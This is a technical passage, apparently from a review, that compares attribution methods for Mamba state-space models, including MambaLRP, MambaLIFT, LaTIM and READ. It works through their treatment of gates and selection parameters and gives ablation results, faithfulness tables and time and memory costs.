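The scan rule is by far the most important. Without it, the score falls by 71% on film reviews and by 97% on photographs, where the ranking becomes barely better than random. In transformers, by contrast, treating attention weights as constants brought only a small gain. The difference may be because a scan's coefficients multiply one another over many steps, so changing one token's step size affects the weights of all earlier tokens. This may make the gradients through these coefficients especially noisy.

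The SiLU rule improves the score by only about 2%, which could be noise. Leaving SiLU out of the full-block matrix also barely changed the heatmaps in Wolf and colleagues' tests.

Leaving the gate's doubling in place doesn't conserve relevance, yet it scores higher on both datasets than holding the gate constant, which does. So conservation doesn't guarantee a faithful ranking. In both of the better versions, the gate's branch gets as much relevance as the scan's. These results are also evidence against the way H treats the gate, although nobody has compared H directly with a halved version.

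An equal split was no better than random for LSTMs but works for Mamba's gate, probably because it is applied less often. An LSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate at every token, so an equal split halves the relevance of the past at every step. After ten tokens, less than 0.1% would be left on the direct path through the memory, even if the network had forgotten nothing. MambaLRP halves relevance only once per block and treats the decays inside the scan as constants, just as the signal-only rule treats an LSTM's gates.

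A sigmoid gate lies between 0 and 1 and mostly controls how much of a signal gets through. Mamba's second branch may well carry content of its own, because it can take large values of either sign before its activation and large positive values after it.

These ablations use the perturbation test that was also used to tune the rule for convolutions. Each removes one rule and keeps the others, so it shows how useful that rule is in this combination, but not how well it would work alone. MambaLRP also scored higher than the other methods that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested.

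### The relevance that biases absorb

Even with all the repairs, the token scores don't add up exactly to the logit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted the sum of the scores against the logit for many inputs, on both the film-review classifier and Vim-Small. They found that the two differed widely for gradient times input but were much closer for MambaLRP, and they attribute the remaining gap to biases in the linear and convolution layers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues found a similar gap in transformers and suggest the same cause.

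For example, if the logit is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, it equals 5. The inputs get scores of 6 and −2, which add up to 4, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias. If the bias is negative, the token scores can add up to more than the logit.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues describe a variant that divides the bias's share equally among the inputs. The scores in the example then become 6.5 and −1.5, which add up to 5, but each input gets credit for 0.5 that came from the bias. By default, they leave the bias's share with the bias, as MambaLRP does.

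## What is missed when the selection parameters are held constant?

Inside the scan, MambaLRP and implicit attention matrices credit a token only for the content it adds to the state, not for changing how much earlier information the state keeps.

For example, suppose the state of one channel is 2 when a token arrives whose value there is zero. A typical token would have a decay of 0.9 and leave a state of 1.8, but this one has a large step size, so its decay is 0.1 and it leaves 0.2. It has lowered the state by 1.6, yet its contribution α_ij x_j and its relevance in MambaLRP are both zero. If the readout weight is 1, the earlier tokens share the remaining 0.2, and the scores don't show that they would otherwise have shared 1.8. (The token can still get relevance through other channels or through the block's gate.)

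A heatmap of the weights α alone might highlight this token, since a large step size also increases its input weight B̄. But the heatmap would look the same if the state had been empty, with nothing to erase.

Measures from control theory can have the same gap. *X-VMamba* (2025) scores image patches by "controllability", or how strongly an input can steer the state. One version uses the formula B²/(1 − Ā²). With B = 1, a patch with a decay Ā of 0.9 scores 5.3 and one with a decay of 0.1 scores 1.0, so the patch that erases more of the past scores lower. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) describes a related score for text, which uses a backward recurrence to measure a token's influence on all later outputs.

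### The case for holding them constant

Holding the parameters constant conserves relevance and may remove much of the noise in the gradients. The strongest evidence is the ablation by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, in which faithfulness fell sharply when they let gradients flow through the parameters.

But that ablation tested only one way to credit selection, the ordinary gradient, which is particularly bad at detecting erasure. With A = −1, decays of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to step sizes of about 0.1 and 2.3. At a step size of 2.3, the state is already almost empty, so a slightly larger step would change little. Multiplying the derivative there (−0.2) by the change in step size (2.2) gives −0.44, but the state actually changes by −1.6. The ablation therefore doesn't show that selection deserves no credit.

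Arras and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for assigning no relevance to LSTM gates. They expand the product of gate and signal around the nearest point where the product is zero. There the signal is zero and the gate keeps its actual value, so the gate's share of the relevance is zero. In effect, the rule compares the actual input with one whose content is missing but whose gates are unchanged. This comparison is reasonable, but by design it leaves out the input's influence through the gates.

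The arithmetic test that favoured this rule also excluded control, because Arras and colleagues left out separate marker tokens, for which the right amount of relevance is unclear. Even on this test, the rule did worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, which they took as a sign that its gates might also be storing the numbers. In the coin game, rules that gave the gate a share of the relevance detected both the moneybag and the moves that led to it.

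### How much selection matters in trained models

Ignoring selection would do little harm if trained models hardly used it. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on an image classifier that combines Mamba layers with attention. They replaced Δ, B and C in all six Mamba layers of the smallest model with averages over 256 images. Each position kept its own average, so the parameters could still vary across the image but no longer depended on its content. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, 20% of the 3.90 points lost when they disabled the Mamba layers completely. The figures for two larger models were 32% and 28%. Most of what the Mamba layers contribute to this classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't require selection that depends on the image.

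Copying text, by contrast, depends heavily on selection through B and C. Kousar and Zia gave a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model sequences of random tokens, each repeated once. Normally, the model's loss was 5.81 lower on the second copy than on the first. Replacing B with its average at each position reduced this benefit to 0.23, and replacing C reduced it to 0.37. Replacing the step size, Δ, reduced it to 2.70, so selection through Δ mattered here as well, though less.

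These experiments measure how much a model's performance depends on selection, not how much credit a particular token should get. But they suggest that holding the selection parameters constant may miss much more in a language model that retrieves earlier text than in an image classifier.

### MambaLIFT: explaining a difference

To credit a token for lowering the decay from 0.9 to 0.1, a method needs to know where the 0.9 comes from. MambaLIFT, which Kakati and Puhan developed for VMamba, gets it from a reference input. It runs the model on the image x and on a reference x_ref, such as random noise, and explains the difference between the two logits for the chosen class:

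f(x) − f(x_ref).

This follows DeepLIFT, a 2017 method for ordinary neural networks. Below, δ before a quantity means its value for the image minus its value for the reference. A backward pass computes a multiplier m for each quantity, and the quantity's relevance is m times its change. The rules for m are:

- In a linear layer, the multiplier passes back through the weights. Biases drop out because they are the same in both runs.
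- For an activation or another function of one variable, the derivative is replaced by the ratio δy/δx. If x didn't change, the method uses the ordinary derivative at the reference.
- In a product y = ab, each factor's relevance is its own change multiplied by the average of the other factor's two values.

The third rule is the half-and-half rule that DeltaTrace also uses. The relevance of a is b_ref δa + ½ δa δb. The first term is the effect of changing a alone, and the second is half of the effect that arises only when both factors change.

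Take the decay and the state from the earlier example, and suppose that in the reference run the decay is 0.9 and the state is 0. The product is then 0 for the reference and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the actual input, so there is a difference of 0.2 to explain:

| Factor | Reference | Actual | Change | Average of the other factor | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
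| Old state | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The token that erased the state now gets −0.8, and the earlier tokens get 1.0 instead of 0.2. These numbers can be understood by changing the factors one at a time. If the state changes first, the product rises from 0 to 1.8, and the decay then reduces it by 1.6. If the decay changes first, the product stays at 0, and the state then raises it to 0.2. The decay's average effect over the two orders is −0.8 and the state's is 1.0. The average over all orders is called the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among its contributors.

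The term that writes a token into the state, Δ_t B_t u_t, has three factors (u_t is the scan's input, called x_t in earlier formulas). Here each factor gets the effect of its own change, half of each effect it shares with one other factor, and a third of the effect that all three share. For y = abc, this gives

R_a = b_ref c_ref δa + ½ c_ref δa δb + ½ b_ref δa δc + ⅓ δa δb δc.

For example, if the step size rises from 1 to 2, B from 1 to 4 and u from 1 to 2, their product rises from 1 to 16. Their shares are 4, 7 and 4, which add up to the increase of 15. These shares are again Shapley values, but only for this one product; the complete explanation is not a Shapley attribution of the network.

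### Separate shares for each mechanism

VMamba reads each image in four scan directions, along rows and columns. Within each direction, MambaLIFT separates the relevance that passes through the scan into three parts:

- Selection is the relevance that flows through Δ, B and C. For the step size, the method adds the multipliers from the decay and the writing term.
- Recurrent content is the relevance that flows through u_t as it enters the state.
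- The skip share flows through the direct term D u_t.

The method also records how much relevance bypasses the scan through the residual connections or the small feedforward network in each VMamba block. Each pixel's score is the sum of the shares that reach it along all these paths.

In VMamba-T, the smaller of the two models that Kakati and Puhan tested, the residual path carried between 38% and 84% of the relevance in each block. Content in the scan had positive total relevance in all 14 blocks, while selection had negative relevance in nine. The effects that a method misses by omitting selection would therefore be mostly negative in this model, like the erasure in the example. Selection's share of the relevance depended more on the choice of reference than content's share did.

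Computing the extra detail makes MambaLIFT slower than MambaLRP. With four references processed one after another, it took 8.7 seconds per image on VMamba-T, compared with 0.06 for MambaLRP. Processing the references together reduced this to 3.2 seconds. Part of the gap comes from MambaLIFT's use of 64-bit arithmetic. Kakati and Puhan tested only VMamba versions with a state of size 1 and no output gate, so it isn't known how well the method works on Mamba language models, which have output gates and larger states.

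### A conservation audit and a fault it missed

Kakati and Puhan checked conservation at 138 points inside VMamba-T and 194 inside the larger VMamba-B. The largest relative errors were 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, about the size of 64-bit rounding errors. With MambaLRP, the sum of the pixel scores differed from the logit by a median of 31% on VMamba-T and 19% on VMamba-B.

These figures are not directly comparable, as Kakati and Puhan point out, because the two methods explain different quantities. MambaLRP explains the whole logit, including the part that comes from biases and LayerNorm's added constants, whereas MambaLIFT explains a difference between two logits, in which these constants cancel. The gap is also little evidence of how MambaLRP performs on Vim-Small, the model its developers tested it on. Vim-Small has no feedforward networks between its Mamba blocks, and its normalisation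 layers add no constant, so relevance can get lost in fewer places.

Exact conservation doesn't even guarantee that the code is correct. Kakati and Puhan planted four faults in their own code to see whether their tests would catch them. The conservation check missed a wrong derivative for SiLU, which the code uses only when the activation's input is the same in both runs.

Wrong scores can pass this check. Suppose a SiLU's input is the sum of two values, and between the reference and the image one rises by 1 while the other falls by 1. The sum stays at 0, where the slope of SiLU is 0.5. If the next multiplier is 1, the two values should get relevances of 0.5 and −0.5. With a faulty slope of 3, they get 3 and −3. Both pairs add up to zero, so the total is right either way.

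A second test did catch the fault. When the reference is almost identical to the image, MambaLIFT's multipliers should approach the ordinary gradient, and with the wrong derivative they didn't. (This test requires the basic rule for convolutions. In its main experiments, MambaLIFT gives extra weight to some contributions, much as MambaLRP does for images.)

### Rules that conserve relevance but disagree

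Correct software still leaves a choice of rules. Kakati and Puhan replaced some of MambaLIFT's rules on 1,000 images and compared the new pixel rankings with the originals:

| Rule | Total relevance ÷ logit difference | Rank correlation with the original scores |
|---|---|---|
| Split the three-factor product in two stages | 1 | 0.995–0.997 |
| Give shared effects to the factor that changes last | 1 | 0.83–0.85 |
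| Pass relevance to the old state using only the actual decay | 1 | 0.94 |
| Pass relevance to the old state using only the reference decay | 1 | 0.54 |
| Leave shared effects out of the three-factor product | −0.007 | 0.15 |

The first four rules conserve relevance, but one of them produces a very different ranking. In the worked example, the rule that uses only the actual decay gives the earlier tokens 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the erasing token nothing, as MambaLRP does. The rule that uses only the reference decay gives the earlier tokens 1.8 and the erasing token −1.6. MambaLIFT gives 1.0 and −0.8, halfway between the two.

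In VMamba, crediting tokens for what they erase apparently has a limited effect on the ranking. The rule closest to MambaLRP's treatment of the decay still has a correlation of 0.94 with the original. When Kakati and Puhan counted the step size's effect on writing but not on the decay, the correlation was 0.935. When they counted its effect on the decay but not on writing, the correlation was 0.763. So the step size's effect on writing new content influenced the ranking more than its effect on forgetting old content.

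These comparisons show how much the maps differ, but not which is more faithful. The perturbation test gives only weak evidence that crediting selection helps. With a mean-colour reference, MambaLIFT scored no better than MambaLRP on the images used for tuning, and it scored higher only with noise references.

For Gated DeltaNet, Liang and colleagues' DeltaTrace divides the change in the whole recurrence twice, passing relevance back once through the actual decays and once through the reference decays, then averages the two results. MambaLIFT averages at every step instead. The two procedures agree for a single token but can differ over several. If two tokens in a row both lower the decay from 0.9 to 0.1, MambaLIFT passes relevance back over the two steps with a factor of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. DeltaTrace's averaging would give (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.41, leaving aside the delta rule's own corrections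 to the state. Both procedures conserve relevance, so checking conservation can't show which factor is right.

### The choice of reference

The reference can change the scores even more than the rules do. Kakati and Puhan compared the scores from several references with those from a uniform image in the mean colour:

| Reference | Logit difference | Rank correlation with mean-colour scores |
|---|---|---|
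| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Strongly blurred image | 8.53 | 0.30 |
| One noise image | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 |

The black and mean-colour references leave almost the same logit difference to explain, but they produce nearly unrelated rankings. One reason is that a pixel's relevance is its multiplier times its change from the reference, so a black pixel scores zero against a black reference, even if it belongs to the object the model recognised. Kakati and Puhan average over four noise images in their main experiments, but the resulting scores still have a correlation of only 0.39 with the mean-colour scores.

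For text, the reference also determines how much of the context counts as changed. In DeltaTrace, the user chooses which tokens to replace. Suppose that replacing the erasing token would restore the decay of 0.9. If the user replaces only this token, the old state is 2 in both runs and the token gets the full −1.6. If the user also replaces the earlier tokens, and this leaves the old state at 0 in the reference run, the erasing token gets −0.8. Both scores are correct, but they are measured against different references.

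### Why the shares don't predict removal

In tests by Kakati and Puhan, a mechanism's share was a poor predictor of how much the logit would fall without it. They reset one mechanism at a time to its reference values, left the rest of the computation unchanged, and measured the drop in the logit. With noise references, the rank correlation between relevance and the measured drop was 0.29 for recurrent content, −0.09 for selection, and 0.24 for the whole scan branch.

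The most striking mismatch was for memory. Kakati and Puhan define its share as the part of the relevance that the scan reads out at least one step after it enters the state. On 250 images with noise references, this share was 30% of the logit difference. They then prevented differences between the two runs from carrying over from one step to the next, in every block at once. The logit rose by 29% of the difference, whereas it should have fallen by about 30% if the share predicted the effect.

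The decay example shows how an exact account can fail in this way. Resetting only the decay to 0.9 raises the product from its actual value of 0.2 to 1.8, so the decay's effect is −1.6, twice its share of −0.8. Resetting only the state to 0 lowers the product to 0, so the state's effect is 0.2, although its share is 1.0. The shares add up to 0.2, the effect of resetting both factors, but neither share equals the effect of resetting its factor alone. In a full network, later layers also respond to the change, which can make the mismatch larger.

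The problem is the size of the change, since relevance and measured effects differed by at most 0.14% when Kakati and Puhan used a reference very close to the image. Kousar and Zia's experiments also show that effects in such networks are not additive. Freezing the selection parameters in one layer of their smallest model lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points, but freezing them in all six layers lowered it by about one and a half times the sum of the separate losses.

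## Can token contributions be read from a forward pass alone?

Mamba-Attribution, MambaLRP and MambaLIFT all need a backward pass. Two newer methods, LaTIM and READ, use only values that the model computes in the forward pass. Both rely on the fact that, once the coefficients are known, the scan's output at position i is an exact sum of vectors, one per token. Token j's vector has one entry per channel, α_ij x_j, where the weight α_ij and the value x_j are specific to that channel.

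Rollout averages the weights over the channels, so weights of opposite sign can cancel. Keeping each token's vector postpones this loss of information. The gate multiplies each coordinate by a known number and the block's final projection is linear, so both can be applied to each token's vector separately.

### LaTIM: splitting the activation

LaTIM, which Pitorro and Treviso presented at ACL 2025, carries these vectors through the whole Mamba block. The difficult step is the SiLU activation before the scan. Its input is a blend of a few neighbouring tokens, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each token's part of the blend anyway, as if it were additive:

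v_(i←j) = Σ_p α_ip SiLU(u_pj)

T_i(x_j) = W_o (z_i ∘ v_(i←j))

Here u_pj is the part of the blend at position p that comes from token j, z_i is the gate, W_o is the final projection, and α includes the scan's direct term. The sum runs over token j's own position and the few after it that the convolution reaches. The published formula starts the sum one position too late. In Mamba-2, the normalisation after the gate divides by a number that depends on all the tokens. LaTIM holds this number fixed at its actual value, so the normalisation acts on each vector separately.

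The approximation can be poor for a single blend. If two tokens each add 1, the true output is SiLU(2) = 1.76, but the approximation gives SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) = 1.46. If they add 2 and −2, the true output is 0, but the approximation gives 1.52. Pitorro and Treviso also tried first- and second-order Taylor expansions of SiLU around zero, but these had larger errors in every layer.

They also built a version with no approximation error by further training a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model while gradually removing its SiLU activation. After fine-tuning on German–English translation, this model scored 83.3 on COMET, a measure of translation quality, compared with 83.6 for a model given the same extra training with SiLU kept. LaTIM's word alignments were equally good for both. So the approximation did no visible harm on this task, although its errors were more than twice as large in the deeper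 layers as in the early ones.

Token contributions can add up exactly without retraining. The full-block matrix and MambaLRP treat SiLU's factor σ(u) as a constant computed from the whole blend. The parts 1 and 1 then become 0.88 each, which adds up to 1.76, and the parts 2 and −2 become 1 and −1, which adds up to 0. LaTIM's derivation rules out this constant factor because it only allows functions applied to one part at a time. Pitorro and Treviso don't compare the two approaches.

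### From a vector to a score

Each contribution is still a vector, and LaTIM has three ways to turn it into a number. The ℓ2 version takes its length. The ALTI version, adapted from a method for transformers, measures how much closer the token's vector brings the sum to the full output y_i:

C_ij ∝ max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. The scores in each row are then rescaled to sum to 1. The ALTI-Logit version takes the dot product of the vector with the output embedding of the predicted token, the weights that turn the model's final vector into that token's logit.

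Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 3), (−2, 0) and (1, 0), so the output is (2, 3), and the predicted token's output embedding is (1, −1):

| Token | Vector | ℓ2 | ALTI | Dot product with output embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Token 1 dominates the layer's output but has no direct effect on this logit. Token 2 has the largest effect on the logit, but ALTI gives it zero because its contribution opposes the rest of the output. The first two scores describe what a layer does at a position, and only the third depends on what the model predicts.

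The dot product assigns credit to positions inside the network, where each position already holds a mixture of tokens. To trace this credit back to the input tokens, ALTI-Logit multiplies each layer's dot products by a rollout of the ALTI scores from the layers below and sums the results. The dot products keep their sign, but the rollout is non-negative, so it can't represent a token that opposed the others in those lower layers.

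### LaTIM's results on copying and translation

Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM on tasks where they could say in advance which tokens should matter. In the first, models with 13 million parameters learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A good map of the layer that does the copying should link each copied token to its source or to one of the source's two neighbours. They scored the maps by average precision, which is 1 if every expected pair ranks above all the others.

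The second task was translation into English. The alignment error rate compares the links in a map with reference links between source and translated words, and lower is better. One set of references came from people and another from an automatic aligner. The translation columns below are for the 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 model:

| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 (higher is better) | Copying, Mamba-2 (higher is better) | German, human references (lower is better) | German, automatic references (lower is better) |
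|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention, averaged over channels | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LaTIM (ℓ2) | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| LaTIM (ALTI) | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The comparison with the averaged matrices is convincing because both methods describe a single layer, and keeping the vectors nearly halved the alignment error on the human references. On copying, the gain was large for Mamba-2 but modest for Mamba-1.

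The comparison with MambaLRP is less clear because MambaLRP traces the output through all the layers, whereas the table shows the single-layer methods at whichever layer gave the lowest alignment error. MambaLRP had a lower error than ALTI-Logit, the other method that combines layers. On the human references, its error came close to that of the best single layer.

These tests measure agreement with an expected alignment rather than faithfulness to a prediction. A translation model may use context that no aligner would link to the current word, and a faithful map would score lower for showing it. The expected pattern for copying is better justified, since the copied token has to come from the source. But Pitorro and Treviso widened that pattern to three diagonals after the models looked slightly off-centre in their heatmaps, so it isn't fully independent of the methods it evaluates. They didn't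 check the scores by removing tokens.

They also applied the ℓ2 version to pretrained Mamba-2 models on two retrieval tasks. In one, the text hides one or more keys, each with a number, and the model must give the number for a requested key. With 1,024 tokens of text, the 370-million-parameter model was right every time with one key but 33% of the time with four. With four keys, it was right 54% of the time when the requested key came first and 27% when it came later. (The paper reports this as a decline of 101%, but the accuracy halved.) For one wrong answer, LaTIM's map highlighted both the correct number and the wrong one the model gave, while the averaged matrix also highlighted words such as "mentioned".

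In the other task, the models had to name the three most frequent words in a text. One word occurred 68 times, and its first few occurrences received much higher scores than the rest. Pitorro and Treviso suggest this decline may explain why the models miscount.

### READ: unrolling at the class token

Explaining a video classifier doesn't require a full token-to-token map, because there is only one output to explain. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain VideoMamba, which divides each frame into patches and scans the patches of all frames in both directions. VideoMamba computes its prediction from a class token placed before the first patch. This token receives nothing from the patches in the forward scan, where it comes first, but it comes last in the backward scan, so the state there includes contributions from the whole clip.

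READ unrolls the backward scan at that one position. This amounts to computing the class token's row of the implicit attention matrix, with the values included. In each block, the score of patch p is

φ_p = Σ_c w_c α_c(cls, p) u_c(p), with w_c = z_c (g · W_c).

Here u_c(p) is the scan's input at patch p in channel c, z_c is the gate at the class token, W_c is the channel's column in the final projection, and g is a direction that represents the chosen class. The patch's total score is the sum over all blocks.

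READ's formula resembles the one for MambaLRP inside the scan, R_j = Σ_i g_i α_ij x_j, but it keeps only the term for the class token and replaces the gradient from the backward pass with an estimate based on g.

### The class direction

If g is the classifier's weight vector for the class, which is the obvious choice, a patch can get credit without changing the logit. This is because VideoMamba normalises the class token's vector before passing it to the classifier, so the logit depends on the vector's direction and not its length. For example, suppose the class weights are (1, 0) and the vector is (3, 4). Leaving out constant factors, the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. A patch that adds (0.3, 0.4) lengthens the vector without changing its direction, so the logit stays at 0.6, but the dot product of the patch's contribution with the class weights is 0.3.

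To avoid this, READ uses the gradient of the normalised logit, which is unaffected by changes in length. At (3, 4) this gradient is proportional to (0.64, −0.48), and its dot product with (0.3, 0.4) is 0. In VideoMamba, the component of the class weights that this removes is 32–44% as long as the full weight vector.

A single gradient is accurate only for small changes, but the median block changes the class token's vector by 24% of its length, and the first block changes it by 97%. READ therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from the vector before the block to the vector after it, as MambaLIFT and similar methods do for a whole input. This requires no further runs of the model, because it uses only the final normalisation and vectors from the forward pass. The dot product of this averaged gradient with a block's whole update equals the change in the normalised logit, apart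 from rounding. The patch scores cover the part of the update that comes through the backward scan.

### Returning credit to patches

The convolution blends each patch with up to three others before the scan, which displaces the raw scores by an average of 1.16 patches. READ passes each block's scores back to the blended patches in proportion to the sizes of the convolution's taps. An exact split would also depend on the patches' values, whereas READ assigns credit through a large tap even if that tap multiplied a value of zero.

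Trędowicz and colleagues found that this correction was reliably better than a simple one-patch shift on all three datasets, using 2,000 clips from each. Smoothing the scores further made them worse, which is evidence against the idea that blurrier maps do better. Keeping the signs of the taps made the result worse than a random map. But swapping the filters between channels worked just as well on one dataset, so the correction depends more on the typical shape of the filters than on what each channel does.

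READ then makes two adjustments that do not follow from the decomposition. It keeps only the 96 channels with the largest w_c in each block, and it multiplies each score by the square of an agreement factor. This factor is the absolute value of the sum of contributions divided by the sum of their absolute values. Contributions of 1 and 1 agree fully and keep their score of 2. Contributions of 3 and −1 also sum to 2, but their agreement factor is 2/4, so the score is multiplied by 1/4 and drops to 0.5. When scoring whole frames, READ also divides by the square root of how much could have reached the class token from that frame, regardless of what the frame showed.

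### What the ablations support

The ablations use a version of the perturbation test that ranks either patches within each frame or whole frames. Removed parts take the clip's mean colour, and the score is the area under the curve when restoring the most relevant parts first minus the area when removing them first. Because the curves track a probability, the scores aren't on the same scale as the ΔA_F values for logits. The datasets are Something-Something v2, which shows hands manipulating objects, and Kinetics-400, which shows human actions:

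| Version of READ | Something-Something, patches | Something-Something, frames | Kinetics, patches | Kinetics, frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights as direction | 0.348 | 0.156 | 0.396 | 0.130 |
| Gradient at the final vector | 0.360 | 0.151 | 0.420 | 0.144 |
| Path-averaged gradient (READ) | 0.364 | 0.154 | 0.433 | 0.144 |
| Path-averaged gradient, no later adjustments | 0.364 | 0.174 | 0.426 | 0.128 |

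The choice of direction affects how well patches are ranked, and most of the improvement comes from accounting for the normalisation. Averaging along the path adds a smaller gain. The later adjustments help on Kinetics, but on Something-Something they lower the score for frames and do not improve the score for patches.

The agreement factor has the weakest support. Leaving it unsquared improved all six scores when removed content was replaced with the mean colour (patches, frames and both together on the two datasets). When Trędowicz and colleagues instead deleted patches from the sequence, the unsquared factor was worse for patches and better for frames. They kept the square as a single setting for all cases. Squaring also makes the maps sparser, which makes them easier to read but isn't evidence of faithfulness.

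### Where exactness ends

READ's sum is exact within one scan. Across blocks it is a first-order estimate, because READ assumes that everything after a block passes the block's output on unchanged. As a result, READ misses or misplaces two kinds of influence.

The first problem is mixing, which also affects raw attention. If block 1 copies information from patch 1 into the position of patch 2, and block 2 moves it from there into the class token, READ attributes the contribution to patch 2. MambaLRP would trace the information back to patch 1, and ALTI-Logit's rollout is meant to do the same.

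The second is the gate. Trędowicz and colleagues ran the content of one clip through the network with gates taken from another. The model predicted the second clip's class in 88% of pairs on Something-Something and 92% on Kinetics. When they transferred Δ, B and C instead, it predicted that class in at most 2% of pairs, no more often than with no transfer. They used only 40 pairs per dataset, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

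Trędowicz and colleagues take this as support for READ, since it keeps the gate, the decisive quantity, at its true value. The result may also point to a weakness. READ treats the gate as a constant, so no patch gets credit for setting it, even though the class token's gate in later blocks depends on what earlier blocks collected from the patches. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that MambaLRP ranked better when the gate's branch received half of the relevance than when it received none. Nobody has tested a version of READ that credits the gate.

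LaTIM also keeps the gate constant, and the activation makes its sum only approximate within a block. Neither method credits tokens for their effect on the selection parameters, and MambaLRP does not either.

### Time and memory

Skipping the backward pass may save only a few hundredths of a second per explanation on a small model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues timed attribution methods on a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, using short biographies as input and one A100 graphics processor. With Mamba's optimised software, MambaLRP took 0.031 seconds per explanation and gradient times input took 0.034, though both use a backward pass. Integrated Gradients took 0.97 seconds because it averages gradients at 30 points between a reference input and the actual one.

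They timed the attention-based methods only without the optimised software. Without it, MambaLRP took 0.43 seconds, rollout 2.2, Mamba-Attribution 2.7 and Integrated Gradients 22.8. The times for rollout and Mamba-Attribution depend on the researchers' own code, since no public version for language models existed.

Trędowicz and colleagues measured time and memory on VideoMamba-M, the largest of three sizes, with an RTX 4090. A prediction alone took 37 milliseconds and 0.51 GB. The table gives what each explanation added:

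| Method | Extra time (ms) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| READ | 125 | 3.47 |
| READ, streaming | 172 | 0.06 |
| MambaLRP, optimised | 143 | 7.01 |
| MambaLRP, released code | 19,807 | 6.08 |
| Layer-CAM | 194 | 5.67 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 2,017 | 5.47 |

Layer-CAM is a general method for image models that combines a layer's activations with their gradients. (The paper's main text gives lower times for the same model, such as 88 milliseconds for READ, but these match the totals for the smaller VideoMamba-S in its appendix.)

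The released MambaLRP code is slow because it steps through the sequence one position at a time in Python. With the coefficients held constant, the scan is linear, so Trędowicz and colleagues could run its backward pass through Mamba's optimised software. This made MambaLRP about 140 times faster and left the token rankings unchanged. READ is only slightly faster than this version of MambaLRP, and READ's streaming version is slower. MambaLIFT remains far slower than MambaLRP.

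READ's clear advantage is memory. Each block's scores depend only on that block, so the streaming version adds them to the total and discards the block's data before moving on. It produces exactly the same map as the ordinary version. A backward pass normally needs the activations of every block, so its memory use grows with model depth. From the smallest VideoMamba to the largest, the extra memory for optimised MambaLRP rose from 1.74 to 7.01 GB, while streaming READ stayed at 0.05–0.06 GB. Including the model, the totals for VideoMamba-M were 7.52 GB with MambaLRP and 0.57 GB with READ.

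The gap would probably shrink with gradient checkpointing, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues recommend for long inputs. Checkpointing stores only some activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, adding roughly the compute of another forward pass. VideoMamba-M has 32 blocks, so 7.01 GB is about 0.2 GB per block, and a program that holds one block's activations at a time might need less than 1 GB. Trędowicz and colleagues didn't test this.

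Storing every implicit attention matrix is impractical for video. A 16-frame clip has 3,137 tokens, and VideoMamba-S has 768 channels and two scan directions, so the matrices take 56 GB for one block and 1.3 TB for the whole model. With 32 frames, the total is 5.3 TB. Trędowicz and colleagues cite this memory requirement as their reason for excluding Mamba-Attribution from their comparison.

But Mamba-Attribution only needs the average over channels. A program can compute the matrices one at a time and add them up, storing about 40 MB per block for 16 frames, though the computing time would still grow with the square of the clip's length. The size of a complete LaTIM map also grows with the square of the input's length. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the contributions in one layer fill about 4 GB if a program stores them for every pair of positions. Explaining a single position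 takes only 4 MB per layer. Pitorro and Treviso report no running times.

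## Which method is most faithful on the same model?

MambaLRP has the best record so far. It came first in its developers' tests, and two teams with rival methods found that it beat every general-purpose method they tried. Of the rival methods, MambaLIFT did slightly better than MambaLRP on VMamba, and READ ranked video frames better on two of three datasets. None of these teams compared MambaLRP with the full-block matrix, which is the main gap in the evidence.

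### Text classifiers and Vim

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text datasets. The tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), identify which of five medical occupations a short biography describes (Medical BIOS), decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI), and choose one of six emotions for a tweet (Emotion). They also tested an image model, Vim-Small, on ImageNet photographs.

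The table gives ΔA_F for the largest text model and for Vim-Small. Logits differ in magnitude between models and datasets, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | SST-2 | Medical BIOS | SNLI | Emotion | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | −0.747 | −4.228 | 0.209 |
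| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
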